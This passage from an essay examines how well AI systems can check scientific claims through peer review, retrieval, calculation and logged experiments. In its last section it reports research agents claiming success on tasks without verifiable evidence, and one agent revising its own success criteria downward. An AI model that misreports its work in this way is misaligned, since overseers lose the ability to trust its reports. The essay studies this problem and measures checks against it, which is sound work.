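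The physicists had several reasons. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the author had achieved little in science. The paper and the journal cited the same small circle of people. The argument looked like a typical attack on relativity, and the field had long ago stopped taking such papers seriously. The physicists were right about the detectors, which first registered a gravitational wave in 2015.

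Collins and Thorne argue that this sort of judgement is largely tacit, meaning that people can't state it as rules. Specialists acquire it mainly through conversation in small groups, while language models learn from writing and don't take part in those conversations. A model might get similar results by detecting which ideas rarely appear in respectable journals, but this method would also reject every new idea. The physicists could make exceptions, as they did when they considered a claim by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, that his own type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

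Independent evidence shows that AI systems lack some of this insider knowledge. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. One of the main causes of the AI reviewers' mistaken criticisms was a poor grasp of the methods that are standard in a particular subfield. A newcomer to the subfield might make the same mistakes.

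The story of the ignored paper does not show that judges need direct experience. Several of the physicists' reasons for ignoring it rest on facts that are now easy to look up, including an author's publication record and a journal's pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne reply that it is hard to say how much self-citation is too much, and joke that their own paper, which cites Collins heavily, might fail the test. More importantly, the physicists set the paper aside without testing its claim about the detectors, relying on what they knew about people and journals. A good checking institution is supposed to save its members effort in this way. A model lacks access to the physicists' conversation here, but people could provide some of it. Collins and Thorne themselves imagine placing a model that can follow speech among such a group.

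A related objection is that reviewers judge well because they have done experiments themselves. Someone who has spent years in a laboratory knows how instruments drift and samples get mixed up, and will suspect such problems in a paper that does not mention them. Collins, however, spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and learned much of what they understand by talking to them, although he concedes that he still lacks a general apprenticeship in physics. His success suggests that much of an expert's judgement can be learned through conversation. But the people he talked to had run experiments, and he would have learned much less from people who had only read about them.

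### A sealed room with a thermometer

A thought experiment can separate what a group achieves by criticism from what it achieves by observation. In it, twelve reviewers sit in a sealed room with a large library and no instruments. They are honest, well trained and from varied backgrounds, and their discussions meet all of Longino's conditions for good criticism. Somebody slides a note under the door with the claim that the hot spring in the valley comes out of the ground at 70 °C. Forty books in the library give the same figure.

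The reviewers can learn a lot from these books without ever having been near the spring. They might discover that 39 of the books copied the figure from the other one, so the forty are no better evidence than one. They might also read in an old diary that a traveller dropped a beeswax candle into the spring and fished it out unmelted. Beeswax melts at a little over 60 °C, so the water was probably cooler than that, and they reject the claim. They have combined two observations, of the candle and of the melting point, that nobody had put together before.

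However, they cannot learn from the library whether the temperature is 45 °C or 55 °C, or whether the spring has cooled since the traveller's visit. Even if they argued until all twelve settled on 55 °C, their agreement would not support that figure.

Suppose a pipe now carries water from the spring into the room, and the reviewers have one thermometer. One of them reads 48 °C. The other eleven can rely on her reading, which can show that forty books are wrong. They should still ask whether the water cooled in the pipe and whether the thermometer shows zero in melting ice, and a second person should repeat the reading. Criticism alone could not give them a temperature, but it can now make a rough measurement dependable. The reviewers will also be warier of other claims in the book that gave 70 °C, and will doubt any theory that requires the water to be nearly boiling. But the measurement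 doesn't show whether people in the valley live longer than their neighbours.

The argument is therefore right that not every member has to observe the world, but it does not follow that nobody has to. Language models that review each other's work using only text are like the twelve reviewers before the pipe arrived. Their library stores other people's observations, so they may do well on questions that earlier observers have answered, even when the answers are scattered. They can also settle questions that need no observation, such as whether a proof is valid.

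Models are more vulnerable when the scientific literature itself changes. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model answered that they do not, in line with the evidence. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had just promised a large research effort on the causes of autism and said that it would consider vaccines. Collins and Thorne plan to keep repeating the question to see whether the answers change as the literature does. Reviewers who had only texts would have little basis for detecting carefully invented data in a new paper.

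### Whether an AI system can be a peer

Even a panel of models with instruments might lack something human reviewers have. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*, argues that a reviewer does more than find errors. A peer takes part in the same disputes as the author and cares how they turn out. A language model has no stake in whether a finding is true, belongs to no scientific community and cannot be embarrassed about being wrong. Bhardwaj adds that authors can question human reviewers and persuade them, but it is unclear what persuading a machine would mean, or who is responsible for a decision it has shaped.

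Much of this is irrelevant to whether a criticism is correct. A program can correctly point out that the hospital's trial is too small even if it doesn't care. Kim and colleagues combined their scientists' ratings into a measure of whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. An AI reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers, because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine and probably included more minor points. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

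Scientists who have received such reviews often like them. The artificial intelligence conference AAAI-26 produced AI reviews alongside human ones and surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The experts' ratings of individual criticisms are better evidence, because the survey was optional and a review can seem accurate to its reader when it isn't.

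The point about embarrassment is weaker than it looks, because science relies much more on authors' fear of exposure than on reviewers'. Bhardwaj's objection is therefore more serious for AI systems that write than for those that review. The model that wrote the hospital's memo has no reputation to lose, so nobody has much reason to get the memo right unless a person or organisation is accountable for it.

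One compromise is to divide the reviewer's job. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that machines could take over verification, such as checking references, while a human expert judges a paper's significance and watches for the machine's biases. It asks whether a paper would then need any further reviewers. But a second human opinion is probably most useful for judging significance, because so much of the disagreement at NeurIPS came from reviewers' individual opinions. Bhardwaj accepts that AI could free reviewers for harder judgements, but warns that help can easily become authorship. A tired reviewer, for example, may paste in the machine's report.

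### Reviewers with the same blind spot

The last step in the argument is that people can build such an arrangement around language models. One problem is that copies of the same model are not independent reviewers. Twelve copies have learned the same things from the same text, so asking all twelve is closer to asking one reviewer twelve times than to asking a panel of twelve.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch to the remaining box. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. Collins and Thorne gave 20 models from about ten companies a version set after an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching, and none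 considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, though all ten people whose answers the researchers counted did.

The human sample was tiny, and the researchers had discarded four other replies, two of them for giving no explanation. The models date from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do. But it illustrates how a panel can fail, because the models would have voted 20 to 0 and their unanimity would have looked like strong confirmation.

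Kim and colleagues found a similar tendency in reviews of real papers. Their three AI reviewers came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In pairs of reviews of the same paper, the criticisms overlapped by 21% when both reviewers were AIs but only 3% when both were human. Adding a second AI reviewer therefore brings in fewer new criticisms than adding a second human, though overlap is not always bad, because two good reviewers should both notice a serious flaw. But about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were unlike any that a human reviewer had raised, so a mixed panel would find things that a purely human one would miss.

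The best response to the problem is to give the reviewers different evidence. Two copies of one model could correct each other if they read separate thermometers, whereas two very different models that rely on the same book might well repeat its mistakes. Human panels have shared blind spots too, as when every cardiologist on a panel forgets about older patients. An institution built around language models would need to combine them with databases, calculations, experiments and people, so that no single gap in the training text affected every check.

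### How review changes the share of false claims

Juan Gutiérrez, a mathematician, has put the argument into equations. Gutiérrez (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, which he revised in November 2026, describes people and language models passing statements to one another. At any moment each statement is either true or false, and four processes change the balance:

- drift (p), in which a true statement becomes false, as when "12% of patients" turns into "12 patients" in the retelling
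- fabrication (λ), in which someone or something introduces a new falsehood in place of a truth
- self-repair (q), in which the source of a false statement corrects it
- outside detection (d), in which another member of the network catches a false statement and has it corrected

Each letter stands for a rate. If p is 0.02, for example, 2% of the true statements drift into falsehood in each round. When f is the share of statements that are false, the share after one more round is approximately

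next f = f + (p + λ)(1 − f) − (q + d)f

The middle term counts the true statements that become false, and the last term counts the false ones that become true. The share stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

f = (p + λ) / (p + λ + q + d)

Gutiérrez illustrates this with p = 0.02, λ = 0.055 and q = 0.05. Without outside detection, 60% of statements end up false. Adding one outside reviewer with d = 0.19 lowers that to about 24%. He chose these parameter values to show how the model behaves and did not estimate them from data, so the drop is not a finding about real systems.

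How much additional reviewers help depends on whether they check continuously or in rounds. If they check continuously, so that their rates add up, nine members are enough to bring the false share below 5%. If everyone works in rounds, no number of reviewers can bring it below about 7%, because even if they corrected every false statement in each round, 7.5% of the true ones would go wrong in the next round.

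Gutiérrez turned the model into a procedure called the Flaws-of-Others algorithm. Several agents, which may be language models, people or programs, first answer the same question separately. Each is then told to find flaws in the others' answers. An agent called the harmonizer combines all the criticisms into one judgement, which the other agents use to revise their answers, though they can rebut points they think are wrong. The cycle repeats until the answers stop changing much or a set number of rounds has passed, and the user receives the harmonizer's final version.

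Having the agents answer separately at first is a good feature, because they cannot copy mistakes from work they have not seen. The rule of stopping when they agree is more worrying, because the reviewers in the sealed room could agree without any evidence. Gutiérrez acknowledges that repeated revision tends to pull answers towards a consensus and suppress minority explanations. His paper contains no experiment to test whether the algorithm reduces errors. The algorithm also needs much more computation as agents are added, since nine agents that all criticise one another form 36 pairs.

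Another of his equations shows what happens when the critics share a blind spot. Suppose that a fraction α of claims are false, that none of the critics can see a fraction c of those errors, and that each of m critics independently catches any other error with probability s. If someone corrects every error that the critics catch, the fraction of claims still false is

α × [c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^m]

If 20% of claims are false, a quarter of those errors are invisible and s = 0.5, one critic reduces the false share to 12.5% and three reduce it to about 7%. Ten reduce it to about 5%, and a thousand would do no better, because the invisible errors alone make up 5% of all claims. Gutiérrez concludes that only something new, such as another source of evidence, a tool or a human expert, can reduce the share below 5%.

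Neither equation allows review to do harm. Gutiérrez treats false alarms as extra work for whoever has to deal with them, and assumes that repairs introduce no new errors. In practice, a reviewer can talk an author out of a correct claim. A simplified version of his model, which is not in his paper, can include this. Let a be the rate at which true claims become false for any other reason, b the rate of self-repair, d the rate at which reviewers detect and correct false claims, and e the rate at which they wrongly reject true claims and put false ones in their place. Then

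false share = (a + e) / (a + e + b + d)

The table applies this to an unreliable source (a = 0.10, b = 0.05) and a more reliable one (a = 0.05, b = 0.10).

| Review | d | e | False share, unreliable source | False share, more reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Corrects false claims and never rejects true ones | 0.15 | 0 | 33% | 17% |
| Corrects false claims and rejects a few true ones | 0.15 | 0.03 | 39% | 24% |
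| Rejects true and false claims equally often | 0.15 | 0.15 | 56% | 44% |

The reviewer in the bottom row is equally likely to reject a claim whether it is true or false. The unreliable source's false share still falls from 67% to 56%, but only because random changes pull any collection of claims towards half true and half false. The same reviewer raises the more reliable source's false share from 33% to 44%. A fall in errors is therefore not enough to show that a reviewer can tell true claims from false ones. Review helps dependably only to the extent that the verdict carries information about the truth, which in this model means that d is larger than e.

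A reviewer who only deletes doubtful claims does less damage than the formula implies, because a mistaken deletion removes a truth without adding a falsehood. But false alarms are common enough to matter. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated human reviewers. Detection rates alone can also overstate the skill of a reviewer who raises many objections. In *FLAWS* (2025), a test that uses machine-learning papers with planted errors, the best models of the time identified at most 39.1% of the errors when they could name ten suspect passages. Being allowed to name more passages makes a reviewer more likely to find the error but also more likely to criticize sound passages.

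Both rates depend on the claim as well as the reviewer. For the hospital's undersized trial, anyone who applies the formula correctly will reject 150 patients per arm and accept 290, so d is high and e is close to zero. For the claim that the drug works in patients over 80, a panel with only the existing literature can reasonably object that nobody has tested it. But the panel has little more evidence for deciding whether the claim is true than the reviewers had when they argued over 45 °C and 55 °C.

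## Checking answers against retrieved documents

Retrieval fetches documents for a language model to use, which gives it something like the library in the sealed room. The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, many of them at Facebook. Their system looked up passages of Wikipedia before answering. Today's chatbots usually search the web, and the model itself determines when to search.

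Retrieved documents can act as an outside check on a model's answers. They can correct the model's memory while it writes, and citations let a reader or another program compare the finished answer with the sources. Both uses depend on finding the right documents and reading them correctly.

### From question to citation

Suppose a doctor at the hospital asks a chatbot whether the heart failure drug keeps patients, many of them over 80, from being readmitted. The model must first decide whether to search the web. If it doesn't, it answers from memory and may guess. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Part of the difference between models comes from their developers' instructions. When the researchers gave an older OpenAI model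 the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634.

If the model does search, it has to turn the question into a query. Amani and colleagues also studied conversations donated by 613 people. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts were longer than 20 words, but almost all the models' queries were shorter than about 15. Shortening a question can remove important details. The doctor's question might become "heart failure drug readmission benefit", which leaves out the patients' age and may favour pages that report a benefit. Models partly make up for this by sending several queries, typically two to four per prompt, and revising them based on the first results.

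The search engine then ranks documents. Many retrieval systems, including the one from 2020, convert the query and each stored passage into lists of numbers, q and p, and rank the passages by

score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

The system learns these numbers from examples, so that passages likely to help with a question get high scores. But the score measures relevance, not truth. A paper that found fewer readmissions and one that found no difference may score about the same, and so may a careless summary of either. The ranking can also miss the best document. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI asked six models with search tools questions about the news. The models were weakest at finding the relevant reports.

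Next, the model chooses what to read. A search tool often returns only a short extract from each page, and the model usually relies on the extract instead of opening the page, as Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. When writing reports on 65 research questions, OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The extracts Luna worked from had a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. An extract that short could easily omit the sentence in a medical paper that limits a finding to patients under 75.

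When the model writes the answer, it combines retrieved text with information from its training, and the reader cannot tell which is which. Amani and colleagues found that claims without support in the search results were often inaccurate. The last step is to attach citations, and even when a claim is correct, the model may cite a page that does not support it or cite nothing. Many claims in the study drew on pages that the model had found but did not cite.

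Searching improved accuracy for three of the four models. The researchers had another model score each answer's accuracy on a scale up to 5, then turned search off and repeated the prompts for which each model had chosen to search. With search, GPT-5.3-chat's average rose from 2.81 to 3.50, Grok-4.3's from 3.30 to 3.81 and DeepSeek-v4-flash's from 2.50 to 3.13. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most often, fell from 3.41 to 3.29. The scores are rough, since human raters came within one point of them only 67–77% of the time, so Claude's small decline may mean little. Still, it is fair to conclude that searching more often does not guarantee better answers.

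### Errors that enter between the source and the report

Long reports add more places for mistakes. In a "deep research" system, several programs built on language models divide the work. Some search and summarise, others write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They tested three leading open-source systems on 20 questions and compared sentences from each program with the material that program had received. A sentence failed if it went beyond that material or did not carry the right citations forward.

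Programs that summarised one document at a time did best. They made mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the program that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. Across the three systems, the programs that wrote notes from such summaries made mistakes in between 47% and 71% of sentences. Current models can evidently report what a single paper found, at least when given the paper. They do much worse at combining several papers and keeping track of which paper supports which claim.

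Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors in AI-Q's final reports and found that 84.7% began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Many of the faulty sentences may therefore have been true, but readers could not have confirmed them by following the citations. The researchers told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it extracts from the original sources instead of other programs' notes. Together, these changes raised by 5% the share of claims that their citations supported. An automatic judge made all these classifications, and it matched people's verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences, so the large differences between programs are more reliable than the exact rates.

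### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard, a test they released in February 2026, to be difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks follow-up questions until the conversation has three turns. The model being tested must cite a source for every factual claim.

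For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 opening questions per field and picked up to five claims at random from each answer. An automatic judge searched for each cited source and opened it, including PDF files. It recorded a reference failure if the source did not exist or any detail of the citation was wrong, and a content failure if the source did not fully support the claim. The judge agreed with human readers on content 87.9% of the time. For programming, it examined whole answers and failed any that contained an invented package, installation step or function.

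The table gives the percentage of claims (for programming, of answers) that failed.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

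Search halved Opus's average failure rate and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than a quarter. Opus with search had the lowest average of any system in the test, but it still failed on three claims in ten.

Search prevented a larger share of reference failures than of content failures. On research questions, Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and GPT-5.2-thinking's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. (One claim can fail both ways.) A paper's title and authors appear in many places on the web, so a single search can confirm them. Its detailed findings often appear only in the full text, which may be a PDF that the model's search tool cannot open.

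The choice of sources may also explain why the two models differ so much. Claude cited encyclopedias and similar sources far more often, whereas GPT more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia articles are easier to open and summarise correctly, so Claude's choice of sources may account for some of its advantage, though a scientist might not prefer those sources.

The failure rate rose with search in two cases, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus on programming. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 answers, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Most of Opus's rise came from Elixir, a less common programming language, where its failure rate went from 23.3% to 32.0%. Its failure rate in R did not change. These results are weak evidence that search did harm, but they show that it can fail to help.

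The models made more errors in longer conversations about law, research and medicine because they reused their earlier mistakes. Depending on the model, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question appeared again later in the conversation. A false statement from the first turn may therefore still influence the model's answer after it retrieves a document in the third.

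The judge in HalluHard uses retrieval to check finished work, and the web searches for judging ten answers cost only about 11 cents. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 30 of 100 claims are unsupported and that the judge is right about 88% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. If an editor deletes every claim the judge rejects, about 4 unsupported claims and 62 supported ones remain, so the unsupported share falls from 30% to about 6%. The editor also deletes about 8 supported claims. A real judge might do worse on the hardest claims, and it would check only whether the source supports a claim, not whether the source is right.

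### Why other tests report far fewer errors

HalluHard's rates look very high next to those OpenAI published for GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI's tests included FActScore, in which a model writes short biographies and a grader checks the individual facts. Without browsing, OpenAI measured error rates of 3.7% for GPT-5-thinking and 24.2% for its older model o3. With browsing, the rates were 1.0% and 5.7%, a reduction of about three-quarters for each model.

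OpenAI also checked answers to the kinds of questions people ask ChatGPT. It reported that, with browsing on, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% of o3's. It published no comparable figures with browsing off, so its results don't establish how much browsing helped.

| Test | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Biographies | A false claim | 1.0% (GPT-5-thinking) |
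| ChatGPT traffic | Users' ordinary questions | An incorrect claim | 4.5% (GPT-5-thinking) |
| HalluHard | Specialist questions with follow-ups | A wrong citation, or a claim its source does not fully support (in programming, an answer with an invented element) | 38.2% (GPT-5.2-thinking) |

GPT-5.2-thinking is the newer model, so the higher rate must come from the test. FActScore uses biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, and the model's memory and search results are both likely to be good for these people. HalluHard concentrates on specialist details that few documents contain. It also applies a stricter standard. If a model correctly states that a trial enrolled 412 patients but cites the wrong paper, FActScore would count the claim as correct, while HalluHard would count it as a failure. HalluHard would also fail a two-part claim if the source supports only one part.

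Both standards are valid. A patient who wants to know what a drug does mainly needs true statements, and a 1% error rate on well-documented subjects is impressive. Someone writing a clinical guideline also needs to trace each statement to its evidence, so the stricter measure is more relevant to the hospital's memo.

Law has a similar need for traceable claims, and some judges have sanctioned lawyers who filed briefs citing invented cases. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. The tools retrieve material from the companies' own legal databases, and some providers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations or had promised "hallucination-free" citations. The tools gave false or misattributed answers between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose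 model. A company can honestly guarantee that every case its tool cites exists, but that guarantee covers only reference failures. These tools are now at least two generations old, and current versions may well be better.

Magesh and colleagues describe a mistake in which LexisNexis's tool set out the standard for judging abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case is real and the court did adopt that standard, so checking that the case existed and what it held would not catch the mistake. A checker must also look for later documents that changed the law.

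Google's FACTS benchmark, from December 2025, scores models separately on questions they must answer from memory and questions for which they can search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% on the memory questions and 83.8% on the search questions. The scores were 55.8% and 77.7% for GPT-5, and 30.6% and 73.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The 43-point gap between Opus's scores does not measure what search adds, because the two sets contain different questions. Claude models also tended to decline questions they were unsure of, which earned no more credit on the memory test than a wrong answer. The search scores can still be compared with each other. They span 11 points across the three models, compared with 46 points for the memory scores, which suggests that a model's memory matters less once it can look things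 up.

FACTS also includes a test in which the model receives the document and only has to answer from it without inventing anything. The same three models scored between 62% and 70%, so finding the right document is only part of the difficulty.

### Claims stronger than their sources

The models in HalluHard are now about a year old. The most recent evidence on their successors comes from Singha Roy and colleagues, who in October 2026 looked at a subtler content failure they call smoothing, in which the sources partly support a conclusion but the model states it more firmly or broadly than they justify. In one of their examples, a report stated that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem in training AI systems on data from several institutions, but the cited papers showed only that it reduced the problem.

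To measure smoothing, the researchers extracted the main conclusions from each report. One program searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge then compared the conclusion's wording with all this evidence and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), where 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially overstated. The search for contrary evidence is important because a check that looks only for support will often find it.

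On 65 research questions, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Luna 5.6 overstated 27% and 29% of their conclusions, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Severe overstatement, a score of 4 or 5, was much rarer for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, at 2–6%, but reached 35% for Gemini. These rates are not comparable with HalluHard's, since they cover only the main conclusions of long reports and use a graded scale. Scoring overstatement also requires judgement. When two people scored 73 of the claims, they gave the same score 58% of the time, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts that a claim was materially overstated. The true rates could be much lower, but the gap between Gemini and the other models is too large for scoring errors to explain.

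Since the models opened so few of the pages they cited, the researchers gave Luna and Sonnet the full documents. They also instructed the models to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table gives the share of overstated conclusions in each case.

| | Luna 5.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports, written with web search | 29% | 61% |
| With the instructions | 26% | 44% |
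| With the full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The full documents contain the passages that would lead the model to qualify its claims, and the instructions prompt it to use them. Either has a limited effect without the other, but together they removed more than half of the overstatement without any change to the models.

Another experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues comes closer to peer review. They had Luna and Sonnet revise their own reports and scored the results against criteria written by experts. When the models revised without new material, Luna's score rose by 0.4 points and Sonnet's by 1.1, and neither change was statistically significant. When the models received the evidence for and against their conclusions, Luna gained 4.4 points and Sonnet 12.0. The revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, and longer reports have more chances to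 satisfy the criteria, so some of the gain may reflect coverage more than accuracy. Even so, the comparison supports the view that models improve little by rereading their own work without new evidence.

Human authors exaggerate too, but perhaps less than models do. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee of about 4,900 model-written summaries of scientific texts. These summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to make a finding sound more general than it was.

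### Documents as testimony

A document records what someone claimed, so a model that reported every source perfectly would still repeat the sources' errors. If a paper's data are wrong, a faithful summary of the paper is wrong too, but it would pass every test in HalluHard because the source exists and supports the claim.

Retrieval can also cause a model to make errors that it would not have made from memory. Singha Roy and colleagues review a 2026 study by Zhu and others, which found that a single misleading document can lead a research system to a false conclusion. A careful human reader might distrust one paper that disagrees with twenty others, but a system that uses only a few extracts may not retrieve the others.

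Retrieved documents may also copy one another, as the books about the hot spring did. Amani and colleagues found that each chatbot's search tool returned a limited number of results and strongly favoured certain websites. A good check would follow the citations back to whoever made the observation, then look for corrections, retractions and attempts at replication. Search makes this much quicker, and a model can do much of the work. But a model can find a retraction only after somebody has noticed the fault and published the retraction.

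These limits affect the four faulty claims in the hospital's memo very differently.

The invented paper is the easiest to catch, and a program could search for every reference before anyone reads the memo. HalluHard's results suggest that models with search still get about 6–7% of references wrong, so the check is worth running separately from the model that wrote the memo.

An extract from the misreported trial that mentioned the drug and readmissions might seem to confirm the false claim. But the finding of no difference is probably in the abstract or the results, so a program that opened the paper and compared it with the memo would very likely detect the contradiction. Checking after the fact should work best for this kind of error, because models summarise single documents well.

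Retrieval is less suited to checking the claim that 150 patients per arm are enough, and redoing the calculation is more dependable. A search could find the standard formula or a textbook table with the answer, but it could just as easily find a published trial that enrolled 150 patients per arm to detect a larger fall in readmissions, and the model might treat that as support.

The remaining claim is that the drug works in patients over 80. The retrieved trial papers would give the participants' ages, and a checker that looked for limits as well as support could point out that none were over 80, so the memo's claim goes beyond the published evidence. A model prone to smoothing might instead turn "the drug reduced readmissions in patients aged 50 to 75" into a statement about heart failure patients in general.

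It is harder to establish that no evidence exists, because a search can come back empty either when nobody has done a study or when the search has missed it. Suppose the doctor initially thinks it equally likely that such a study exists or not. If the search would find an existing study 90% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance that there is one to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

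If the search would find such a study only half the time, the chance that one exists is still 33% after the search finds nothing. This is why researchers conducting systematic reviews, which try to gather all the studies on a question, search several databases and publish their search terms. Two to four short queries from a chatbot are much weaker evidence that nobody has tested the drug in these patients.

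## Checking answers with programs, proof checkers and experiments

Retrieval shows what other people have written about a claim, but it is better to test some claims directly. A program can recompute the size of the hospital's trial, a proof checker can check whether a theorem follows from its definitions, and a laboratory can test a drug on living cells. The result then decides the matter, regardless of how confident the model sounded or how many reviewers agreed with it.

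These checks involve very different amounts of the world outside the computer, and each takes something for granted.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation or other code | These inputs produce this output | The inputs and the method suit the question |
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated definitions | The formal statement means what people intended |
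| Simulator | This would happen if the simulator's assumptions held | The assumptions are close enough to reality |
| Laboratory instrument | The apparatus recorded this | The apparatus measured what people think it measured |

### Running the calculation

The memo's claim that 150 patients per arm suffice is easy to check. A model with a programming tool can put the numbers into the sample-size formula and get about 290 per arm. It can also simulate 10,000 trials with 150 patients per arm, in which 30% of untreated patients and 20% of treated ones return to hospital. Only about 5,200 of those trials would reach statistical significance, far short of the 8,000 that 80% power requires. The two methods have little in common, so a mistake in one would probably make their results disagree.

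A program can also confirm a false claim. If the model types 15% instead of 20% for the treated patients, the formula gives about 118 per arm, and 150 appears to be more than enough. The program runs without an error message and its arithmetic is correct, but the input is wrong. Missing data can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a program calculates the readmission rate among treated patients over 80 and is written to return zero for an empty group. Since the trials enrolled nobody over 80, the program would report that none of these patients went back to hospital.

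Software tests have the same weakness. A test compares a program's output with the expected answer for certain inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. If the same model wrote both the program and the tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding.

### Whether the run took place

Companies and universities now build agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, to do research. A more basic question with these agents is whether they did the work they report.

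Outsiders often cannot tell how well an automated research system's findings have been checked. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems that automate parts of research, most of them in computing. The developers of 83% of the systems had released code, but only 38% had released the execution records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. (A seed fixes a program's random choices so that a second run can repeat them.) Only 38% reported any method of checking that a finding was new. Ding and colleagues call this shortage of checkable evidence the "verification gap". Their sample is small. It also covers only public material, so some developers may have done more checking than they published.

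Releasing code only partly closes this gap. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, point out that running someone's code shows only that it produces certain outputs, which is less than an audit or a replication can show. If an agent tried fifty analyses and released the code for only the most impressive one, that code would run without errors, and running it would not reveal the other forty-nine.

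In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave eight small computing tasks, such as training an image model, to agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In one arrangement, the only safeguard was prompts telling the agents to reflect on and criticise their work. The agents reported success on all eight tasks, but Chen could not verify any of these successes.

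Another arrangement added a check after each run. The agents had to use an experiment log, which gives every run an identifier and stores its files and measurements. A program looked up the identifier, confirmed that the run had finished and checked for every file and measurement the task required. If anything was missing, the program rejected the claim of success.

The full system, EviBound, also had a check before each run. The agents had to specify what evidence would count as success, and the system rejected specifications with missing fields or placeholders such as "to be generated". Seven of the eight tasks passed both checks. The system blocked the other task before it started because its specification still contained placeholders. The eight tasks took 26 minutes, compared with 24 minutes without checks.

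Chen reports that the rate of false claims fell from 100% with prompts alone to 25% with the later check and 0% with both. The 25% figure is misleading because the later check caught both of the false claims it counts. In one task the agent had promised eight measurements and recorded five, and in the other it never saved its output files. Checking the log was therefore enough to stop the false claims, and the earlier check mainly avoided wasted runs. The earlier check also let the agent revise its plan, and in the task with the missing measurements the agent promised only five instead. That may have been sensible, but an agent that can change its own criteria can also pass by lowering them.

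The experiment used one model and ran each arrangement once, and its tables are inconsistent about whether five or six tasks passed with the later check alone. The 100% figure is also hard to interpret because recording evidence was optional in the arrangement with prompts alone, so the agents may have done some of the work without recording it.

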